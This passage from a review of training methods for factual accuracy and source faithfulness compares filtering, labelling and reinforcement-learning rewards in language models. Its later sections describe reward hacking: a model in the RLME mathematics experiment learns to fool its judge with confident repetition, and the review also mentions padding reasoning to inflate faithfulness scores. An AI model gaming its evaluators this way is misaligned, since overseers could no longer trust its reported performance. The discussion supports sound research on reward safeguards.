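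Because the shuffled model was trained on the same examples, the benefit must come from their order. The patch also helped with kinds of fact that it left out. Accuracy on birth years, for example, improved considerably even when the patch contained no familiar birth years. So the final stage does more than refresh particular facts, and probably restores a general way of processing the question.

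A further experiment shows how the damage spreads. Dang and colleagues trained the model on unfamiliar facts in one reasoning task and then tested it on rewritten versions of that task. If the original task was to say whether someone's birth year is odd, one version asked whether it is even, which changes the meaning but almost none of the words. Another kept the meaning and changed the words:

| Test question, compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Fall in accuracy |
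|---|---|---|
| Same question | 1.00 | 25.57% |
| Same meaning, similar words | 0.97 | 18.80% |
| Different meaning, similar words | 0.89 | 16.61% |
| Same meaning, different words | 0.62 | 6.65% |
| Different meaning, different words | 0.52 | 5.90% |

The damage was much more closely related to wording than to meaning. Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues found that new place names do more harm when they look like real ones. The link to wording may also help explain why mixing worked so well for Vicuna, whose source-dependent prompts used fixed instructions that shared little wording with the open requests.

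KnownPatch has not been shown to make a model more faithful to a source. It restores attention to a name in a short question, and a model could attend closely to the name and still ignore the passage beneath it. The main experiments used a small model, though the researchers confirmed their main findings on other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and on real facts. The main experiments also used only three epochs of training, and the researchers say the model needs about 20 to learn most of the facts. A developer who needs the model to learn the new facts thoroughly may therefore have more damage to repair, and the final stage may weaken some of what the model has just learned.

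The same idea could be applied to sources by ending training with examples whose answers depend on a source. If the final stage contained only these examples, the model would probably become more faithful but worse at open requests, as Vicuna did. A short final stage that also included open requests would be safer. ReSet already ends with a mixed stage of 8,000 examples drawn equally from every dataset, but its gains could come from the order, the selection of answers or both. Comparing it with a model trained on the same examples shuffled into the original mixture, as Dang and colleagues did with their familiar facts, would separate the effect of order from that of selection.

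## Filtering and labelling the training data

Besides mixing and reordering training examples, a developer can drop some of them, rewrite their answers, or mark them with a label that the model learns to recognise. Some of these remedies are meant to reduce false statements about the world, and others to make the model use its source. These two goals can require opposite decisions about the same example.

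If unfamiliar facts in the training answers cause factual errors, one solution is to have the model write those answers itself. FLAME (Lin and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on its own answers to requests for facts. Its preference-training stage breaks answers into claims and checks them against retrieved text. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied that stage to the base model LLaMA-3-8B after tuning it on Alpaca. The share of true claims in the model's biographies rose from 42.4% to 47.2%, but its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to varied requests, fell from 51.9 to 46.7 out of 100. Their own method, NOVA, filters the instruction data instead.

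### Keeping what the model already knows

NOVA ranks every instruction example by its familiarity to the base model and its quality, then trains on only the top few per cent. To estimate familiarity, Si and colleagues have the base model answer each request ten times, with some randomness, and compute two scores.

The first score measures how far the ten answers differ from one another. The model's last layer holds a long list of numbers after the final token of each answer, and NOVA treats these ten lists as samples from a bell-shaped distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The score is the entropy of that distribution:

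$$F_{\text{ins}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + \text{constant}$$

A low value means that the answers resemble each other, which suggests that the model knows the subject. The formula cannot be used as written, because the determinant of Σ is zero and zero has no logarithm. Ten answers give Σ at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, while the lists have thousands of entries. The paper's simplified version adds up the eigenvalues instead of their logarithms. This sum can be computed, but it measures the total spread of the answers, not their entropy.

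The second score compares the ten answers with the training answer. A natural language inference model groups answers that entail each other, and NOVA finds the group that best matches the training answer. The score, F_res, is that group's share of the ten. Suppose the request is for the year the Forth Bridge opened and the training answer is 1890. F_res is 0.7 if seven of the model's answers give 1890, and 0 if none do. Familiarity is F_res divided by F_ins, so it is highest when the model's answers agree with each other and with the training answer.

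To protect quality, Si and colleagues trained a small reward model to predict how much language experts had changed each of 3,751 Alpaca examples they revised. NOVA ranks examples separately by familiarity and by quality, then averages the two ranks, so an example ranked 1,000th on one list and 9,000th on the other ties with one ranked 5,000th on both.

Si and colleagues tuned LLaMA-3-8B on Alpaca's 52,002 examples and on Alpaca-GPT4, which has answers written by GPT-4. They compared training on all the examples with training on the 5% that NOVA ranked highest:

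| Training data | True claims, biographies | True claims, long descriptions | Correct answers with passages | MT-Bench | Obeys format rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, all | 42.4 | 83.1 | 39.9 | 51.9 | 38.7 |
| Alpaca, NOVA 5% | 50.3 | 87.6 | 44.8 | 60.5 | 39.1 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, all | 41.9 | 82.6 | 38.1 | 64.3 | 36.9 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, NOVA 5% | 50.5 | 87.7 | 45.3 | 64.6 | 37.8 |

Factuality improved with no loss of instruction following. The biographies also contained slightly more claims than before, so the model did not become more accurate by leaving information out. LLaMA-3-70B improved by a similar amount on biographies, from 53.7 to 60.9.

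Much of this gain may come from selection in general. Three other filters, which ignore familiarity, also raised the biography score on Alpaca-GPT4, by about 5 points compared with NOVA's 8.6. A model trained on a twentieth of the data takes far fewer steps, which leaves it less time to learn unfamiliar facts. But when Si and colleagues switched off one half of NOVA at a time, familiarity clearly made a difference:

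| Selection of 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 | True claims, biographies | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity and quality | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| Familiarity only | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Quality only | 43.7 | 65.2 |

Selecting by familiarity alone gave the most accurate biographies but lowered the MT-Bench score by 16 points. The examples at the extremes of the ranking help explain the drop. The most familiar example in Alpaca is a request for the opposite of "assured" (answer "doubtful"), and the least familiar is a request for five songs for a summer night's party. A model that can name hundreds of suitable songs may still never produce the same five twice. Open requests therefore get low familiarity scores, as unfamiliar facts do, and a training set taken only from the top of the ranking includes few requests like those in MT-Bench.

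Si and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the score on questions answered with passages provided, but GPT-4o awards it by comparing each answer with a reference answer. A model would get full marks if it ignored the passages and recalled the right answer, or if it added unsupported claims to the right answer. NOVA's gain of 5 to 7 points on this score therefore shows that the model answered more of these questions correctly, but not that it stuck more closely to the passages.

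### Cutting or flagging uncertain claims

NOVA keeps or drops whole examples, but a long answer can mix facts the model has learned with facts it hasn't. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) presents UNIT, which splits each training answer into claims and estimates the model's uncertainty about each.

The estimate looks at the tokens that the model would have considered at each point in the claim. A classifier decides whether each alternative would keep the meaning, contradict it, or change the subject. For a token *x*, the measure is

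$$\text{CCP}(x) = \frac{\text{probability of alternatives with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of alternatives that keep or contradict the meaning}}$$

and the uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of these values over its tokens. Take the claim "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890", and suppose that after "in" the model gives 1890 a probability of 0.5, other years 0.3 and "Scotland" 0.2. "Scotland" would make a different kind of claim, so it does not count. The value is 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. If the model has no doubt about the other tokens, the claim's uncertainty is 0.375.

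UNIT labels the most uncertain quarter of claims in the dataset as unfamiliar. This threshold is relative, so the labelled share is the same whether nearly all of the data is familiar to the model or very little is. The uncertainty measure also suits only requests for information. In a calculation, for instance, a wrong step can get a very low uncertainty score because it follows from an earlier mistake.

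The method has two versions. UNIT-cut passes the remaining claims to a language model, which writes a new answer from them, or an apology if no claims are left. UNIT-ref keeps the original answer and adds a closing section that lists the uncertain claims. If there are more than ten, the section contains only a statement that the model is unsure of most of the answer.

Wu, Ni and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B for three epochs on two collections of detailed answers written by people. LFRQA covers seven subject areas, including finance and biomedicine, and LIMA covers general requests. They tested the models on biographies and on subjects that have no Wikipedia page. For informativeness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model trained only on LIMA, under instructions to ignore truth. A score of 50 means that the two models were equally informative. The table shows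 each score with the original data and then with UNIT-cut:

| Model and data | True claims, biographies | True claims, other subjects | Informativeness, biographies | Informativeness, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LFRQA | 50.2 → 70.5 | 73.8 → 88.9 | 15.6 → 10.0 | 18.8 → 10.5 |
| Llama, LFRQA and LIMA | 46.8 → 64.3 | 73.0 → 86.1 | 26.3 → 12.8 | 27.4 → 12.9 |
| Qwen, LFRQA | 49.6 → 54.4 | 80.6 → 83.1 | 47.5 → 39.7 | 39.9 → 45.2 |
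| Qwen, LFRQA and LIMA | 44.6 → 49.9 | 79.8 → 83.0 | 36.3 → 44.7 | 44.9 → 39.0 |

The share of true claims rose in all 32 comparisons, including those with smaller portions of LFRQA. Informativeness fell in all 16 comparisons for Llama and in 5 of 16 for Qwen. Shorter answers tend to have a higher percentage of true claims, so part of the gain may reflect brevity. A biography with 10 claims, 70% of them true, scores higher than one with 20 claims, half of them true, but it contains seven true claims rather than ten.

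The gain for Llama is surprisingly large for three epochs of training. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing unknown facts made almost no difference when training stopped early, because the model had learned few of them by then. But besides removing unknown facts, UNIT-cut replaces long answers with short, safe ones and some answers with an apology, so the model trains on many examples of caution. That change in form probably explains much of the improvement and would also explain why Llama's answers became less informative.

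UNIT-ref avoids the loss of informativeness. Apart from the closing section, its answers did not differ significantly in truthfulness or informativeness from those of ordinary training. But the closing section identified errors poorly. The researchers averaged the share of false claims that the model flagged and the share of true claims that it left unflagged. Random flagging would score 50% on this measure, and the models scored between 48.7% and 55.4%. A model that flagged 30% of its false claims and 22% of its true ones, for example, would score 54%. Even flagging claims directly from the uncertainty estimates, with the best possible threshold, would have scored only 57% to 66%, because a model can be confident and wrong.

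### A token for examples that use their source

NOVA and UNIT are designed to improve factuality. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* instead proposes a way to improve source use, and it keeps every example in the training set. The researchers find the examples whose responses draw on the user's text and add a special token to the requests in those examples before training. The model can then learn to treat the token as a signal to look at what the user supplied.

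The selection rule uses attention. For a response *Y*, the context-dependency score is

$$s(Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\,\max_{h}\,\sum_{x \in U} A_h(y,x)$$

where U is the set of all tokens in the user's turns so far and A_h(*y*, *x*) is the attention that head *h* gives to token *x* while processing response token *y*. In words, the score takes the head that attends most to the user at each response token and averages its share over the response. If a response had two tokens and the shares were 0.8 and 0.5, the score would be 0.65. The researchers marked every response above 0.6, which came to 10% of the requests in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM.

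They computed the scores on one middle layer of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and used the resulting labels to train models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. This saves computing time but is in tension with their argument that whether an example needs its source depends on what the particular model has already learned. TinyLlama may need a passage to answer a question that Llama-3 can answer without one.

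The table gives the change in each score compared with ordinary training on the same data. The first three columns of scores are percentages of answers that contain the reference answer, and MT-Bench is out of 10:

| Data | Model | SQuAD | QuAC | DROP | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | TinyLlama-1.1B | +2.3 | +1.9 | +0.5 | +0.01 |
| ShareGPT | Llama-2-7B | +2.3 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.75 |
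| ShareGPT | Llama-3-8B | +1.7 | −0.3 | +1.0 | −0.28 |
| UltraChat | TinyLlama-1.1B | +1.4 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.21 |
| UltraChat | Llama-2-7B | +2.0 | +1.9 | −0.3 | +0.10 |
| UltraChat | Llama-3-8B | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −0.39 |
| WizardLM | TinyLlama-1.1B | +2.9 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.03 |
| WizardLM | Llama-2-7B | +0.2 | +1.6 | +0.4 | +0.45 |
| WizardLM | Llama-3-8B | +0.3 | +1.4 | +1.0 | +0.41 |

SQuAD scores improved in all nine cases, by 1.6 points on average, and QuAC scores improved in eight. DROP scores barely changed. The largest gain was on the planted-sentence test, where Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT recalled 70% of the keywords, up from 34%. None of these tests penalises unsupported additions, so the results show better retrieval from the source, which is only part of faithfulness.

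MT-Bench scores were unchanged on average but fell in three of the nine cases, once by three-quarters of a point. The researchers suggest that when the marked examples are few and unusual, the model also learns to associate the token with whatever else those examples have in common, such as their style. The evidence for this is mixed. ShareGPT has the smallest share of marked examples and two of the three losses, but WizardLM has fewer marked examples in total and no losses. The losses may be avoidable, since the researchers added the token to every test prompt, including MT-Bench's open requests. In practice, a user or a program could leave it out when there is no source, much as a router would send such a prompt to a different model.

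A threshold of 0.5 may have been a better choice than 0.6. In a comparison on TinyLlama, it gave higher scores on SQuAD, DROP and MT-Bench. The MT-Bench scores were 4.08 at 0.5, 3.83 at 0.6 and 3.68 at 0.7. A lower threshold marks more examples and a more varied set of them. However, TinyLlama's MT-Bench score at 0.6 was 3.74 in the main results and 3.83 in this comparison, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

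### Removing redundant sources and adding false ones

Goyal and colleagues also blame training examples that can be answered without their source, but their first remedy was to remove those examples. This nearly stopped the decline in context reliance on Alpaca. Unlike the special token, this filter discards data, including easy examples that may help the model learn to follow instructions.

Their second remedy adds counterfactual examples, in which the passage and the training answer give the same false fact, so the model has to use the passage. If an altered passage gives the opening year of the Forth Bridge as 1930 and the training answer is 1930, the model can't lower its loss by recalling the true date, 1890. The method worked only on tasks that resembled the added data. Question-answering examples with swapped names made the models rely more on the source in question answering, but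 not in other kinds of conflict. A model might learn to copy a name from a passage and still finish a familiar quotation in the usual way when told to change its ending.

The third remedy restricts which weights training can change. In each attention head, the query and key matrices determine how much attention one token pays to another, and the value matrix determines what information passes between them. Goyal and colleagues trained only the query and key matrices. The model could then learn which tokens to attend to but had less room to store new facts, which the value matrices can hold. It relied on context more on some tasks, but its performance on standard benchmarks could suffer. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained only the attention weights, which protected stored knowledge but improved instruction following less.

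In the one-layer model that Goyal and colleagues analysed, reliance on the source rises and then falls even though the values stay fixed. This may explain why the third remedy has limited effect. Freezing the values should make the decline less severe, but it should not remove the cause, which is the examples that don't need their source.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) relies much more heavily on counterfactual data. It presents ProbeRAG, a system for answering questions from retrieved passages, and cites Goyal and colleagues to justify training on 13,500 mostly counterfactual examples from the ConFiQA dataset. To label the passages, ProbeRAG first uses GPT-4o to split them into single statements and keeps the ten most relevant. A small classifier then uses the model's internal state for each statement to predict whether it contradicts knowledge stored in the model. The system puts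 markers around the conflicting statements, and an extra term in the training loss rewards attention to them.

The paper includes a version without the classifier, the markers and the extra loss term. That leaves ordinary fine-tuning on counterfactual examples with shortened sources, which makes it a useful check on how far the benefit of such data spreads. The scores are F1, and "untrained" means the released model with the full passages:

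| Model | Test | Untrained | Counterfactual data only | Full ProbeRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ConFiQA, single questions | 58.5 | 87.6 | 93.1 |
| | FaithEval | 66.9 | 61.7 | 74.4 |
| | SQuAD with conflicts | 64.5 | 58.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | ConFiQA, single questions | 72.5 | 88.6 | 95.7 |
| | FaithEval | 55.5 | 61.0 | 74.9 |
| | SQuAD with conflicts | 63.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
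| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | ConFiQA, single questions | 58.5 | 87.4 | 95.1 |
| | FaithEval | 68.8 | 68.4 | 74.9 |
| | SQuAD with conflicts | 56.4 | 61.8 | 68.1 |

Fine-tuning on counterfactual examples raised scores on held-out questions from the same dataset by 16 to 29 points. On the other two tests, the change ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 6, even though those tests also involve question answering with false sources. Shortening the passages may have lowered some scores, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the results support the narrower claim that Goyal and colleagues made. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* cites their work as evidence that counterfactual data makes a model rely more on its context, but doesn't mention the limit they found.

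The labels seem to add to the benefit. With the conflict markers and the extra loss term, all three models improved on all three tests. As the researchers gave the extra term more weight, Llama's attention to the conflicting statements kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 64% with a weight of 0.1 and fell to 48% at a weight of 0.5. Attention is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a model uses its source, and so are labels based on attention, like those of the context-dependency score.

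All three test datasets consist of questions with short answers, so they don't measure how the training affects responses to open-ended requests. In earlier experiments, the training data that damaged instruction following most also consisted largely of short answers. A developer who adds thousands of counterfactual questions should probably add open-ended requests too, and test both instruction following and faithfulness to sources.

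### Filters that cannot see the source

A filter for familiar facts may also remove the examples that teach the model to rely on a source, depending largely on whether the filter shows the model the source when testing what it knows. None of these studies tested this, so what follows is an inference from how each filter computes its scores.

| Example | Source hidden | Source shown |
|---|---|---|
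| Name Messi's country, given an overview of his career | Familiar | Familiar |
| Say when trains were running again, given the news item about the bridge | Unfamiliar | Familiar |
| Summarise the news item | Unfamiliar | Probably unfamiliar, since good summaries differ |

A filter based on Gekhman and colleagues' questions, which come without passages, would hide the source from the model. It would keep the Messi example and reject the question about the trains. Goyal and colleagues' filter also hides the source but does the opposite, because it drops answers that are easy to predict. A developer who applied the first filter to source-dependent data would be left mostly with examples that don't need their sources.

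NOVA would probably do less harm. It samples answers to the whole request, including any text in it, so ten answers to the question about the trains should agree even though the closure wasn't in the model's earlier training data. In the Alpaca example that NOVA ranked highest overall, the task is to convert a short record of a person's name and age to another format, and everything in the answer likewise comes from the prompt. But NOVA can't distinguish the question about the trains from the one about Messi, and it would probably reject many summaries, because ten summaries rarely all mean the same thing.

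UNIT-cut could cause a subtler problem if a developer estimated the model's uncertainty without giving it the source, then included the source in training. It would tend to remove claims from a summary that the model could only have learned from the article, and keep those the model already knew. Training on many articles paired with these summaries might teach a model to leave out new information from its source. A faithfulness score would not detect this, because the source would still support every remaining claim.

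One way to avoid the conflict would be to filter examples without a source by familiarity, and examples with a source by whether answering requires it. An experimenter could train one model on data filtered this way and others on data filtered by a single criterion throughout. Testing the models on factual recall, context reliance, unsupported claims in summaries and open requests would then show whether protecting stored knowledge necessarily makes a model worse at using a source.

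## Rewarding faithfulness in reinforcement learning

Filtering and labelling change which written answers a model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning needs no such score because it treats every training answer as right. When designing a reward, the developer must decide how much weight to give faithfulness relative to success at the task, and leaving faithfulness out gives it no weight. OpenAI rewarded InstructGPT for the kind of answers its contractors ranked highly, and the rate of invented content at least doubled during that stage.

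ReSet also scored a model's own answers, but used only the best of them for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also uses the poor answers, by making them less probable.

### Comparing answers to the same question

The studies below all use versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers each prompt several times, and each answer gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

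$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Here R_i is the reward of answer *i*, and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on the size of each update.

Suppose a model answers a question four times, writing out its reasoning in steps. An answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its faithfulness is the share of steps that the source supports:

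| Answer | Task score | Faithful steps | Advantage, task reward only | Advantage, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | +1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.45 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | −1.00 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.34 |

With the task reward alone, training reinforces A and B equally, although the source doesn't support half of B's steps. Adding the faithfulness score to the task reward gives A a higher total than B. If faithfulness counts *w* times as much as the task, C's reward is *w* and B's is 1 + *w*/2, so when *w* is above 2, training rewards C's faithful but wrong answer more than B's correct but half-unfaithful one.

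### Right answers with unfaithful steps

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) counts a reasoning step as faithful if the supplied passages support it or if it follows logically from them. In one example, Qwen3.5-27B had to name the main airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. It correctly named Stockholm Arlanda, but only after recalling that the club is in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, which none of the passages mentioned. Rewarding the right answer reinforces this use of memory along with the rest of the response. In the human-labelled part of the benchmark, 49.5% of the responses with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the right answer. The researchers chose the responses for labelling because model judges disagreed about them, so the share may differ in ordinary use.

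They then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on questions about Wikipedia passages and on logic problems from examinations. The full reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + F_1 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

R_format is 0 if the response has the required layout and −1 if it does not. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer, K is the number of steps, and *s_k* is 1 if a small reward model labels step *k* faithful and 0 otherwise. The comparison runs left out the last term. Two larger models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, judged the steps afterwards:

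| Model | Reward | F1, passages | F1, logic | Faithful steps, Qwen judge | Faithful steps, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | No training | 17.7 | 50.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| | Task only | 39.1 | 53.5 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| | Task and faithfulness | 40.1 | 56.0 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | No training | 49.1 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| | Task only | 53.8 | 70.2 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| | Task and faithfulness | 55.2 | 72.3 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
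| 8B | No training | 53.2 | 69.7 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| | Task only | 60.2 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| | Task and faithfulness | 63.5 | 73.9 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

When trained with the task reward alone, the smallest model (1.7B) more than doubled its score on the passages, but its steps became less faithful. Faithfulness fell less in the 8B model and rose slightly in the 4B model. The table has one figure per setting and no margins of error, so only the 1.7B result is clear evidence that a task reward can harm faithfulness.

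Adding the faithfulness reward gave the best result in every column at every model size, though the gain over the task reward was only about a point for the 4B model. Task scores also rose by 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the two goals did not conflict here. This is probably because Pham and colleagues kept only questions whose answers can be worked out from the text, and careful reading helps with both faithfulness and task performance on such questions. They did not test general instruction following, so their results provide little evidence about open-ended requests.

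The faithfulness scores may be somewhat inflated. The reward model learned from labels on which model judges agreed, and one of those judges, Qwen3.5-27B, also scored the trained models. Responses that exploit a flaw in the reward model could therefore get high scores from the final judge too. Padding is an easier way to raise the score, because both the reward and the final evaluation average over steps. A response with one unfaithful step in four scores 0.75, but adding four steps that merely repeat the passages raises its score to 0.875. Only models judged the responses after training, although people labelled the benchmark.

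Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, also report that rewarding only the final answer makes the reasoning less faithful. When the final answer is right, their method gives each reasoning sentence +1 if a detector finds it faithful and −1 if it does not. When the answer is wrong, the whole response gets the reward for a wrong answer, so a model can't earn credit by filling a failed attempt with safe sentences. When the detector flags a sentence as unfaithful, the method also cuts the response there and has the model write a new continuation from the faithful part. The two versions share a beginning, so any difference in reward comes from what follows the cut.

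They tested the method on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, using five sets of questions with passages. A separate model judge, not the detector, graded the final answers:

| Training | Faithful answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| With rewards for each sentence | 79.8% | 62.3 |

Ordinary GRPO made the final answers more faithful, but the researchers say it made the reasoning less faithful. Measuring only one would misrepresent the effect of training.

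An unfaithful step can accompany a right answer, and the same misreading can cause a wrong answer later. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on such steps, and two small models failed on 59% and 49% of them. These rates are higher than would be typical, because the researchers kept only the question that caused the most errors out of five written for each case.

### Rewarding the choice to answer or abstain

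*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* applies a reward to a narrower decision, whether to answer from the source or say "I don't know". This is its main reward:

| Response | Source sufficient | Source insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | +1 |

These numbers determine how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose it believes the source is sufficient with probability *s*, and that it answers correctly from a sufficient source with probability *q*. Answering then earns *sq* − (1 − *s*) on average and abstaining earns 1 − 2*s*, so answering pays when

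$$s > \frac{2}{3+q}$$

A second version of the reward also gives −1 to a wrong answer from a sufficient source, which changes the condition to *s* > 1/(1 + *q*). The threshold rises only from 0.53 to 0.56 for a model that is right 80% of the time, but from 0.59 to 0.71 for one that is right 40% of the time. Penalizing wrong answers therefore makes the less accurate model much more cautious than the more accurate one.

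The researchers trained four small assistants on data built like PFaithBench, where each question has one source that contains the answer and another that lacks it. For comparison, they broke up the pairs, so that all the sufficient sources came from one type of question and all the insufficient ones from the other. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with over-answering first and over-abstention second:

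| Training data | Questions needing several passages | Questions needing one passage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.6% / 6.5% | 45.4% / 6.0% |
| Several passages always sufficient, one never | 63.4% / 2.6% | 1.4% / 61.7% |
| One passage always sufficient, several never | 3.3% / 95.6% | 83.2% / 1.1% |
| Both sources for every question | 18.1% / 10.6% | 13.7% / 7.7% |

With unmatched data, the model learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the source. The reward was the same in all three training runs, so a sensible reward isn't enough if the data lets the model earn it more easily without checking the source.

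Training on pairs also made the model rely more on sources in a dataset that the researchers used only for testing. When a source stated something false about the world, the model gave the source's answer 47.0% of the time, up from 29.6%, even though the training data contained no deliberately false sources.

The researchers also varied the share of training sources that were sufficient. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's averages over the four parts of PFaithBench, including strict accuracy (pairs handled correctly with both sources), along with its score on IFEval:

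| Sufficient sources in training | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.7% | 8.7% | 33.4% | 76.9 |
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% | 78.8 |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 52.8% | 77.4 |
| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 62.2% | 78.9 |
| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% | 78.5 |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 78.4 |

An even split worked best for this model. Most reading-comprehension data contains only answerable questions, and a model trained only on such questions can end up never declining to answer.

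The paper concludes that the proportions have the same effect under both rewards. That is true of the general trend, but the choice of reward mattered a great deal when the data was unbalanced. With a quarter of the sources sufficient, Llama-3.1-8B reached a strict accuracy of 67.0% on the pairs built from accurate passages under the first reward, but only 1.4% when wrong answers also lost a point. With an even split, the two rewards gave 77.0% and 75.9%. The way GRPO computes advantages may explain the difference. If none of the answers in a group is right, the harsher reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same −1, so every advantage is zero and the model has no incentive to keep trying, whereas the milder reward still scores a wrong answer above an abstention.

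This study did measure general instruction following, and IFEval scores changed by between −1.3 and +3.5 points across 24 trained versions of three models. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on short factual answers lowered IFEval scores by 45 points on average. Reinforcement learning may do less damage because the model learns from its own responses, and the version of GRPO used here also penalises it for drifting from its starting point. However, the two experiments used different models and data, so they don't isolate the effect of the training method.

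IFEval also misses serious failures. The version of Llama-3.1-8B trained only on insufficient sources declined to answer about three-quarters of the answerable questions, yet its IFEval score was higher than before training. Because the benchmark checks only the form of a response, a stable score doesn't show that a model is still helpful when a user supplies a document.

Scoring against a fixed reference answer leaves a model little room to sway a judge with persuasive wording, but the model could still exploit the way the pairs were made. A language model rewrote many of the insufficient sources for both training and testing, so a trained model might learn to recognize signs of rewriting. Testing it on retrieved pages that happen to lack the answer would show whether it had learned to do this. The reward also ignores unsupported statements that accompany a correct answer.

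### A judge's opinion as the reward

Long answers seldom have a single correct wording to compare with. Rentschler and Roberts therefore use a model judge's opinion as the reward, in a method they call reinforcement learning from meta-evaluation (RLME). The judge reads the response and answers general questions about it, such as whether the context supports the answer. With one or more judges *j* and questions *k*, the reward is

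$$r = \sum_{j,k} v_j\,w_k \log p_{j,k}$$

Here *v* and *w* are weights that the developer chooses, and *p_{j,k}* is judge *j*'s probability of giving the desired reply to question *k*. A judge that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, and one that assigns it 0.1 gives −2.30. The method subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing would give some questions more influence than others depending on their difficulty.

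To train for faithfulness, they took 1,600 questions from eight reading-comprehension datasets and used Qwen3-4B-Base as both the model in training and its own judge. One run rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer. Another added the judge's reward for support, after rescaling both rewards so that neither dominated. They then tested the models on held-out questions from the same datasets and on the 300 counterfactual questions from FaithEval:

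| Reward | FaithEval, counterfactual | Eight training datasets | DROP | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2% | 32.8% | 33.3% | 32.7% |
| Exact match | 61.8% | 62.1% | 50.7% | 63.8% |
| Exact match and support | 70.4% | 57.0% | 24.2% | 61.6% |

Most of the improvement on FaithEval came from the exact-match reward, which doesn't score faithfulness. With it, the base model learned to answer questions from a passage, and that skill also helps when the passage is false. The judge's reward added 8.6 points, or about 26 questions.

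Accuracy on DROP fell by more than half, to below its level before training, while accuracy on the other seven datasets fell by about two points on average. Many DROP questions require counting or arithmetic, so the answer may not appear in the passage. A judge asked whether the passage supports a number might therefore reject a correctly calculated answer, which would teach the model to copy a number instead of working it out. Rentschler and Roberts describe only a small average decline and don't examine the larger one on DROP.

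One experiment used grade-school mathematics to study how a model can exploit its judge. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did when rewards were based on known answers. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and state that no other conclusion was possible, which led the judge to approve wrong solutions. Averaging the judgments of four judges did not prevent the collapse, but giving the judge the true answer for 10% of the problems did. Even 1% was enough to avoid most of the damage.

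Every question in the faithfulness experiment had a known answer, but these answers could only be used to check correctness, so nothing checked the judge's decisions about whether the source supported a response. Gaming the judge can't easily explain the gain on FaithEval, because that benchmark is scored against reference answers, but it might still become a problem in a longer run. One safeguard would be to include some examples that people have already labeled for whether the source supports the response.

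Rentschler and Roberts tested only mathematics and questions about passages, so the effect on general instruction following remains unknown here too. Their method could also reward instruction following, since a reward can combine several questions for the judge. In the mathematics experiments, adding a question about length made solutions nearly half as long without a significant loss of accuracy. A developer could similarly ask the judge whether a response does what the user requested. The developer would again need to keep the model from gaming the judge. Reference answers can serve this purpose, but a request for a letter has none, so the developer would probably need some human ratings.
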